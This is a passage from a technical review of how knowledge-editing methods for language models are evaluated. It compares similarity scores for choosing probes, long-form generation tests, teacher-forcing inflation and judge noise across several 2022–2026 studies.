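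GIE takes much more work and computation than a fixed list of prompts. It requires a knowledge graph, thousands of machine-written prompts and a new set of embeddings for every model, whereas CounterFact's prompts come ready-made. Wang and colleagues describe the process as slow and demanding, and they tested only GPT-2 XL because they lacked the computing power to test more models.

### CLaRE: a score from one forward pass

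Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, offer a cheaper way to measure internal similarity. Their score, CLaRE, takes two prompts, one for the fact to be edited and one for a possible probe. The researcher runs each prompt through the unedited model, but only as far as the last of the layers in which earlier work had located factual knowledge. In GPT-J and Llama 3 this is layer 9, and in GPT-2 XL it is layer 18. The score is the cosine similarity of the two states, $h_i$ and $h_j$, at the last token of each subject's name:

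$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

The score is 1 when the states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Baser and colleagues call facts with a high score "entangled".

Text after the subject's name doesn't affect the score, just as it doesn't affect ROME's keys, so "Danielle Darrieux was born in" and "Danielle Darrieux appeared in" would score exactly 1 against each other. The score also resembles the overlap between keys that determines how much of a ROME edit reaches another subject, so it should work for ROME and related methods.

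Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE with ROME, MEMIT and three related editors, on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair and measured the damage to the other in two ways. One measure is the absolute change in the log-probability of the right answer. The other, the logit shift, is the distance between the model's raw scores for all tokens before and after the edit. The table shows the lowest and highest Spearman correlations with each measure across the five editors, for CLaRE and for GradSim, an earlier method that compares the two facts' gradients. A correlation of 1 means that the method and the measure rank the pairs in the same order.

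| Model | CLaRE, answer | CLaRE, logit shift | GradSim, answer | GradSim, logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75–0.82 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80–0.85 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.39–0.47 |

These high correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work on an ordinary collection of facts, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts after AlphaEdit edits. In a random sample, most pairs would show little damage and would be harder to rank correctly. Their comparison of layers, which they say uses the same pairs, gives lower correlations with the logit shift for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71, and they don't explain the difference.

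The correlations with the answer's probability are more useful than those with the logit shift. Adding the same number to every logit increases the shift but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a large shift may have no effect on what the model writes.

Damage was small for pairs of facts that scored below about 0.7 and rose steeply above that, but a high score doesn't guarantee damage. When an edit moved Denmark's capital to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, although the two facts scored 0.88. Baser and colleagues present this as one of several high-scoring pairs with minimal damage, but some of the others are poor examples. After an edit changed Germany's official language to English, the log-probability of Polish as Poland's changed by 1.43. If the logarithms are natural, the probability changed by a factor of about four.

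The threshold also selects very different numbers of probes in different models. In a corpus of 11,427 facts, the most entangled fact in GPT-J scored above 0.7 with 1,257 others, and the most entangled fact in Llama 3 with 89. Baser and colleagues list these as facts that an edit "affects", but they counted high scores and did not measure the damage.

Computing the scores takes few resources. For Llama 3, CLaRE stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, or less than 200 megabytes for the whole corpus. GradSim would need 32 gigabytes per fact, or about 370 terabytes. The reported average speed-up of 2.7 times is less informative, because CLaRE took 0.3 seconds per pair on models with anywhere from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the timings mostly reflect fixed overheads.

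The main extra work compared with a fixed prompt list is therefore building the corpus, which means collecting the facts and writing the prompts. The method can't find damage to a fact that isn't in the corpus. The researcher also has to recompute the scores for each model and find the right layer for each new one, although using the layer a third of the way up lowered the correlation by at most 1.4 points.

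It is less clear how much CLaRE adds to simpler ways of choosing probes. Baser and colleagues compared it only with GradSim, not with neighbourhood prompts or shared wording. CLaRE may partly measure wording. The corpus has only 212 prompt formats for its 11,427 facts, and many begin with "The name of the", which comes before the subject and so affects the internal state. Rizwan and colleagues found that shared words made internal states more similar at every depth of the models they tested. Embedding models, which developers train to compare meanings, separated CounterFact prompts about different subjects almost perfectly but often failed to separate sentences that differed only in a colour or a relation. GIE may have the same problem, because machine-written prompts for the same relation probably share many phrases. One could test this by rewording the prompts and checking whether CLaRE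 and GIE each still select the same facts.

### Finding damage and estimating its rate

Several studies agree that internal similarity helps predict where damage occurs. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports that other facts in GPT-J went from right to wrong more often the closer their keys were to the edited fact's key. This also happened more often where the facts that should have stayed unchanged were densely packed. These are correlations across five editors, and the researchers did not vary the similarity themselves.

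In that study, an average of 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. All of them came from the neighbourhood of an edit, so the figure is very weak evidence about the model's knowledge as a whole. Suppose an edit damages half of the 100 facts most similar to it and 0.1 percent of 99,900 others. A researcher who tests the 100 similar facts finds 50 errors, while one who tests 100 random facts would probably find none. But the overall damage rate is only 0.15 percent, and two-thirds of the damaged facts are outside the group of similar facts.

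A compromise between targeted and random probes is to sample at every level of similarity. If group $b$ makes up a share $w_b$ of all the facts, and a sample from it shows a damage rate of $\hat p_b$, then the overall rate is approximately

$$\hat p = \sum_b w_b\,\hat p_b$$

This lets the researcher use many probes close to the edit and then correct for oversampling them. Each group needs some probes, including the most distant group, because it is usually by far the largest.

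Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) sampled this way in *RippleBench* to study unlearning, which tries to remove a whole topic from a model instead of changing one fact. For each of 584 topics related to biological weapons, they retrieved up to about 1,000 of the closest Wikipedia articles and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them. They then plotted Llama 3's accuracy on 352,961 questions against similarity to the removed topic.

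All eight unlearning methods did the most damage close to the unlearned topic. With ELM, accuracy recovered steadily with distance, but with TAR and GradDiff it stayed low even on distant topics. A test that used only close neighbours could not have shown this difference. Unlearning is meant to lower accuracy near its target, so these results can't show how far the damage from a fact edit would spread.

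The similarity measure also produced poor matches here. The closest articles to "Agent Orange", the herbicide, included a music album of that name, the colour orange and the blood orange. Researchers who group probes by similarity should therefore check the groups' contents.

### When the editor and the test use the same measure

Choosing probes by internal similarity can also favour some editors over others. JNO, the editor from *Revisiting Ripple Effects*, compares each edited fact's key with the keys of a set of facts that should stay unchanged. The closer the nearest one is, the more strongly JNO penalises the size of the edit. If a researcher chose probes by the similarity of their keys, the test would concentrate on the facts that JNO is best at protecting. A good result would show that the penalty works, but not that the editor does little damage elsewhere. Baser and colleagues suggest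 using CLaRE to choose facts for an editor to preserve, which would make CLaRE a poor way to choose probes for testing that editor.

Selective Impact Revision (SIR), the editor that comes with GIE, finds the facts an edit damaged most and edits them back to their original answers. In one example, Wang and colleagues repaired the five facts most similar to the edit, but the model still gave a wrong output for another damaged fact that was among the ten most similar. A test limited to the repaired five would have shown no damage.

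Wording can create the same bias. In 2024, Rizwan and colleagues introduced PENME, a memory-based editor with a small network that learns to separate an edit prompt from unrelated prompts with similar words. They trained the network on CounterFact and used it with Llama 2. On new CounterFact edits, 87 percent of the unrelated answers stayed the same. Only 72 percent did on zsRE, whose unrelated questions share neither words nor meaning with the edit. A version trained on zsRE reached 99 percent. The network trained on CounterFact had learned to handle the difficult prompts in its training data, but it did worse on questions that should have been easier.

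## Reading what the edited model writes

Most of the tests described so far measure a model's next-token probabilities or check a short answer, however the researcher chooses the probes. People also use language models to write whole articles, and an edited model that passes these tests can still write a bad article.

One cause is that small changes add up. Let $P$ be the model before an edit and $Q$ the model after it. For texts $y$ of $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between the two models is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over what the unedited model might have written up to that point:

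$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y)\,\|\,Q(y)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is hardly noticeable at one position, but it adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens. The edited model then gives texts sampled from the unedited model, on geometric average, about a twentieth of their former probability. Similarly, if an edit adds a 0.3 percent chance of an error at each token, a 300-token article has a 59 percent chance of containing at least one such error. The model also continues from text that includes its earlier errors, so later sentences may build on them.

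The model may also bring up the edited subject on its own. Suppose an edit has made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a user asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower. The prompt doesn't mention the tower, but the article probably will. A ROME edit takes effect at the tower's name, whether the user or the model wrote it. This case differs from subject-in-context tests, which put the name in the prompt.

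### ROME's samples and the volunteers

Meng and colleagues already generated longer text in 2022. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with his wife on radiation research. After ROME made the edit, the model wrote that he worked with another physician, Joseph Lister, and in a second sample it credited Curie with the first vaccine.

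They also had the edited models complete a sentence about the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the unedited model called an astronomer. After a KE or MEND edit about Curie, the model wrote that Millikan worked in medicine, but after a ROME edit it still placed him in astronomy. This test uses a neighbourhood prompt and has the model write out its answer. The prompt never mentions Curie, so ROME's good result is unsurprising.

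Other samples show what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where the subject becomes a different kind of thing. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a video game, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. After an FT-L edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island had a university campus. Meng and colleagues say such changes are hard to measure but easy to notice when reading.

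Their automatic scores for generated text would not have caught these errors. One score measures how varied the text's two- and three-word sequences are, and falls when a model repeats itself. The other compares the text's vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property, so it is higher when the text fits the edit. Both scores use text that starts from the edited subject, so neither covers articles about anything else.

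Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to rank passages from the unedited GPT-2 XL, a ROME-edited copy and an FT-L-edited copy. The volunteers made 150 comparisons over 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than FT-L's, but 1.3 times as likely to find FT-L's more fluent. Their automatic fluency scores were almost equal, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for FT-L.

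The fluency result is weaker than its ratio of 1.3 suggests. That ratio means a split of about 85 to 65, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

The volunteers judged only fluency and agreement with the new fact, so a passage could rank highly while making other false claims. In one test, the edit changed Marián Hossa's sport from ice hockey to baseball. The ROME passage also called him the first African-American in the big leagues. All three volunteers who read it ranked it first on both questions.

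### Articles about two linked subjects

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, tested longer text for damage to other facts. For each edit they wrote two prompts, one for an article about the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and one for an article about a closely related subject, such as the Champ de Mars. Each prompt lists properties the article must cover, such as the city, the architect or nearby landmarks, but doesn't give their values. The model answers the two prompts separately.

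To find the related subject, they searched Wikidata for entities linked to both the edited subject and its original object, and took the one with the most links. This produced 3,867 pairs of prompts for CounterFact and 3,522 for zsRE.

Raters then scored the two articles on nine questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions cover five qualities:

- **Edit consistency:** the articles fit the new fact.
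- **Factual consistency:** apart from the edit, the old facts are still true in the articles. This is the counterpart of locality.
- **Internal consistency:** neither article contradicts itself or the other one.
- **Topicality:** each article stays on its subject.
- **Naturalness:** the text reads as if a person wrote it.

In a first survey, computer science students rated articles for 12 CounterFact edits. The articles came from an unedited Llama 2 chat model, from the same model after ROME edits, and from the researchers, who wrote as if the edit were true. The raters preferred the human articles on every quality. They also rated the unedited model above the edited one on nearly everything except topicality and agreement with the edit.

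The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.34 overall. It was 0.55 for edit consistency, 0.21 for factual consistency and about zero for internal consistency. Rosati and colleagues had already replaced some surveys that were careless or agreed poorly with the rest, which raised the overall alpha from 0.30 to 0.34.

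A dozen edits are too few to compare editors, so they trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to imitate the raters. Most of its training examples were ratings by GPT-4. Trained only on GPT-4's ratings, it agreed with the students at an alpha of 0.45, and adding some of the students' own ratings raised this to 0.62.

The table shows its average ratings for Llama 2 chat on 100 CounterFact edits, beside the usual short-answer scores for the same editors. The fine-tuning is again the constrained kind.

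| Editor | Short answers: edit works (%) | Short answers: locality (%) | New fact in subject's article | Old facts in subject's article | Old facts in related article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| IKE | 22 | 52 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| MEND | 49 | 92 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 96 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| ROME | 97 | 94 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 31 | 73 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

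MEMIT and ROME have the best locality on short answers, and IKE has by far the worst. But IKE does much better than both in the related articles, where its text keeps almost as many old facts as the unedited model's, while MEMIT and ROME each lose about two points out of seven.

IKE and MEND did little harm to other facts, partly because their edits hardly appeared in the generated text. The three editors that got the new fact into the subject's article did the most harm. Rosati and colleagues found no significant correlation between edit consistency and factual consistency, probably because they compared individual passages rather than the editors' averages.

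Rosati and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide whether an article supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. People agreed much better on this task, with an alpha of 0.65, and the classifier matched their labels 85 percent of the time. Articles written after ROME and MEMIT edits contradicted more true statements, according to the classifier, than articles from the unedited model or the other editors. The researchers call this factual drift and single out ROME and MEMIT, but constrained fine-tuning was at least as damaging in the ratings for Llama 2 chat.

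The drift depends on whether the edit inserts a false answer or the true one. Rosati and colleagues made both kinds of edit for each zsRE fact. On Llama 2 chat, the false edits lowered the rating for old facts in the related article from 4.1 to 3.2 with ROME and 3.3 with MEMIT. After the true edits, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2, slightly above the unedited model's 4.1. The model had already treated 58 percent of the true answers as true, so many of these edits had little to change. Still, people who use an editor to correct mistakes may see less damage of this kind than CounterFact suggests. In the subject's own article, however, true edits with ROME lowered the rating from 3.2 to 2.4.

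### What the errors look like

Rosati and colleagues read 200 of the lowest-rated CounterFact passages. Some contain damage that a neighbourhood prompt would miss. After a MEMIT edit changed the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, GPT-J wrote that her teacher, Denis d'Inès, had been born in Krakow. After another MEMIT edit changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, Llama 2 described a cosplayer of the same name, born in Russia in 1985.

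Other passages begin in line with the edit, then drift off topic or contradict themselves. An article that put Milan in Japan gradually turned into an article about Tokyo. One about the iPod credited it to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. Both edits would have passed a test of the first few tokens.

These passages are all among the lowest rated, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Unedited GPT-J and Llama 2 also make many errors in long text, which is why the unedited model's old facts score only 4.0 out of 7 in the table.

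### Hardly any correlation with short answers

Rosati and colleagues then compared the article ratings with the usual scores for edit success, generality, locality and reasoning from the new fact. Ratings of factual and internal consistency barely correlated with any of these scores (−0.08 to 0.05). They conclude that evaluating long text measures qualities that short answers miss, perhaps because the usual scores depend on superficial associations between words.

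That is probably right, but noisy measurements also lower correlations. The internal consistency ratings could hardly correlate with anything, because the raters did not agree on them. Locality scores of 94 or 96 percent leave little variation to explain. Even edit consistency, which the raters agreed on most, correlated at only 0.10 with edit success on short answers, although both are meant to measure whether the edit worked. The table above is better evidence that short answers are misleading, because averaging over 100 edits removes much of the noise.

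The automatic scores also matched people's ratings poorly. Across the rated passages, the score for varied word sequences correlated at −0.57 with naturalness, so passages that scored as more fluent tended to seem less natural to readers. This supports the 15 volunteers' doubts about that score. The vocabulary score correlated at 0.06 with factual consistency, but that comparison is unfair because Meng and colleagues designed the score to detect the new fact.

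### How teacher forcing inflates a score

Short answers can also look better than they are because of how researchers score them. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens, whereas in free generation it reads its own. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the correct answer and $\hat y$ what the model has written so far, the predictions at position $j$ are

$$\text{teacher forcing: } \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y^*_{<j}) \qquad \text{free generation: } \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, \hat y_{<j})$$

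Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token.

| Correct token | Free generation | Teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm | Marie | Marie |
| Conrad | Curie | Conrad |
| Röntgen | and | Röntgen |
| Score | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The edited model writes that Marie Curie won the prize. It still scores 67 percent under teacher forcing, because the test gives it the words "Wilhelm Conrad", which make the last name easy to predict.

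The inflation comes entirely from partly correct answers. If a model that always takes its most probable token predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, it would also write the same answer freely, since each token it chose would be the one that teacher forcing supplies. Researchers could therefore remove this inflation by counting only answers with every token correct, although they would still not see what the model writes after the answer.

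That omission matters more. Under the usual method, the researcher reads exactly as many tokens as the correct answer has. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues let edited models write until they stopped on their own and had GPT-4o-mini judge the whole answer. The table shows the percentage of 3,000 single edits to Llama 3 that passed. FT-M is a fine-tuning method that trains on every token of the new answer.

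| Editor | Question alone, cut at answer length | Question alone, natural stop | With instruction, cut at answer length | With instruction, natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 20.2 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 95.4 | 47.8 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.6 | 46.1 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 70.0 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

When the prompt was only the question, letting the model finish its answer halved ROME's score. Replacing teacher forcing with free generation of the same length had lowered the score only from 98.5 to 96.7 percent.

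After giving the correct answer, the edited models repeated it, moved on to something irrelevant or contradicted it. One model answered that April Fools' Day ends on April 1st, then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of these failures are debatable, because the judge was told to count a repeated answer as incorrect, and unedited Llama 3 may also ramble after a bare question. The paper doesn't report how often the unedited model does this. Adding the instruction "Please answer the question" made most of the models better at stopping after the answer, which suggests that the edit was only part of the cause.

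### Edit success and locality in *The Mirage*

These results are about whether edits work. Yang and colleagues took the edits from QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and used only questions that the model had got wrong. In their realistic test on Llama 2 chat, the six editors had an average success rate of 38.5 percent. GRACE succeeded on 1.2 percent of edits and WISE on 21.6 percent, while the other four averaged 52 percent.

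The locality test used one unrelated zsRE question per edit. The next table gives the scores for Llama 3 in percent. In the realistic method, the edited model receives an instruction and generates freely until it stops on its own, and a judging model then assesses the output.

| Editor | 1 edit, usual method | 1 edit, realistic method | 1,000 edits, usual method | 1,000 edits, realistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
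| FT-M | 91.7 | 61.0 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.2 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.4 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Yang and colleagues put the single-edit results in an appendix and conclude that one edit generally has little impact. That understates the effect. GRACE's perfect scores imply that they compared each model with its own earlier answers, so one MEMIT edit changed the judged answer to 12 percent of unrelated questions, though some of those changes may be harmless. The realistic method doesn't always find more damage, since WISE's score on CounterFact rose from 85 to 93 percent.

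Yang and colleagues report clear damage after 1,000 edits. Locality averages 21 percent across three models, but nearly all of this comes from GRACE, whose edits rarely work. The other editors average about 4 percent. The usual method can also greatly overstate locality. With WISE, three-quarters of the unrelated answers appear to survive under that method, compared with one in ten under the realistic method.

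Rosati and colleagues found that a single edit can spoil a paragraph about a related subject. *The Mirage* doesn't show whether this happens, because its locality questions are short, random and unconnected to the edited subject.

### Free generation in 2026

Several editing papers from 2026 have adopted free generation, mostly for very short texts. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report every standard score under both teacher forcing and free generation. After a long sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 with facts from MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-step questions, AlphaEdit's success rate was 91 percent under teacher forcing and 60 percent in free generation. The prompt format also differed, since only the free generation used a chat template.

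Jung and colleagues' locality scores are harder to interpret because they give no score for the unedited model in free generation. In this test, an answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the first 16 tokens. Their own editor, GLIME, scored 38 percent and AlphaEdit 21 percent, and they say that GLIME preserves locality without substantial loss relative to other methods. But GRACE, which matches the unedited model exactly under teacher forcing, at 57 percent, scores 71 percent in free generation. If the unedited model also scores about 71, GLIME has lost nearly half of the correct answers. On Qwen2.5, GLIME scored 36 percent, below AlphaEdit's 51.

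*HoReN* (2026) lets the model read its own earlier tokens but still stops it at the length of the correct answer, so rambling and later contradictions don't count. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies free generation to neighbourhood prompts. It studies models that can fill in the tokens of a text in any order, and scores them by searching the output for the original and new objects. This search would detect that both were missing if a model wrote "Vatican" instead of Paris or Rome. The output is only as long as the longer of the two objects, so the test can't detect anything that goes wrong later.

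There is also an argument against longer outputs. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that most answers in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluators often let the model write up to 512. A test of edit success may then mostly measure whether the model stops after answering. This objection is weaker for locality tests, provided that the unedited model has the same token limit.

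### Noise, judges and expense

Two texts sampled from the same unedited model will differ, which is why CounterFact repeats some of its generation prompts. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but Rosati and colleagues found that it produced much worse articles, so they sampled.

Their ratings for old facts in the related articles had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With that much variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two editors would require about 1,000 articles from each. Rosati and colleagues used 100 edits per condition, which is enough to detect ROME's loss of about two points on Llama 2 chat but not small differences.

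Judges also make errors. GPT-4 matched the human labels for "supports", "contradicts" and "neither" only 69 percent of the time, or 72 percent after seeing eight examples. Current models would presumably do better. Suppose a judge misses 15 percent of contradicted facts and wrongly marks 15 percent of the others as contradicted. If an edit raises the true share of contradicted facts from 10 to 20 percent, the measured share would rise from 22 to 29 percent. The judge's errors would more than double the apparent share before the edit and shrink the measured increase from 10 percentage points to 7.

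Generation also takes far more compute than teacher forcing, which Liu and colleagues describe as a single pass through the model for the whole answer. A 300-token article takes about 300 sequential passes. Ten such articles for each of 2,000 edits would total six million tokens per editor, and a judge would have to read them all. Rosati and colleagues generated 600 articles per editor and model, and tested only one related subject for each edit.

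### Which differences count as damage

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for what an edit may change. The survey by Rosati and colleagues has conflicting criteria for this. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the survey's instructions give an article that puts the Champ de Mars in Paris near the tower the lowest rating for agreement with the edit, but the highest for keeping the old facts. An article that moves the park to Rome along with the tower gets the opposite ratings.

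Rosati and colleagues accept that some drift may be desirable when a new fact implies other changes. Their human-written articles give some idea of how much drift is necessary, since writers who assumed the edit was true still kept most of the old facts. But those writers, unlike the models, were given the correct facts.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking for articles that the new fact shouldn't affect. Jeanne Moreau's birthplace, for example, has no bearing on where her teacher was born. The prompt should still give the model a reason to mention the edited subject, because otherwise the edit may never affect what it writes.

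### Generating from the unedited model as well

The most useful control is to give the same prompts to the unedited model and compare its output with the edited model's. This separates errors caused by the edit from those the model would have made anyway. Rosati and colleagues did this for whole articles, so they could tell that MEND's low ratings on Llama 2 chat were mostly due to the model itself.

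Sampling noise requires a further step, which is to compare the unedited model with itself. Let $d$ be the share of facts in one text that another text contradicts, $u$ and $u'$ two texts from the unedited model, and $e$ a text from the edited one, all for the same prompt. The contradictions due to the edit are then approximately

$$\text{excess} = \mathbb{E}[d(u, e)] - \mathbb{E}[d(u, u')]$$

If the edited model contradicts 30 percent of the unedited model's facts, but a second sample from the unedited model contradicts 22 percent, the edit accounts for about 8 percentage points. The judge shouldn't know which model wrote which text, so that its mistakes affect both percentages similarly. Subtracting then removes most of the false contradictions, though real differences may still look too small.

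This approach would also fill a gap in *KLOD*, which lets the edited model generate freely to check edit success but not locality. Its main locality score measures agreement with the unedited model, and the paper objects that comparing with reference answers would measure something else. It could have compared the two models' generated answers with each other.

A check that takes less compute is to generate text only from the unedited model and calculate the text's probability under both models. The average difference in log-probability estimates the KL divergence over whole texts, and takes one pass per text for each model. A researcher can then read the passages where the probability fell most. But this check covers only texts that the unedited model generates. If the edited model starts to write about Rome in the second sentence, the researcher has to let it continue generating to see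 the third.
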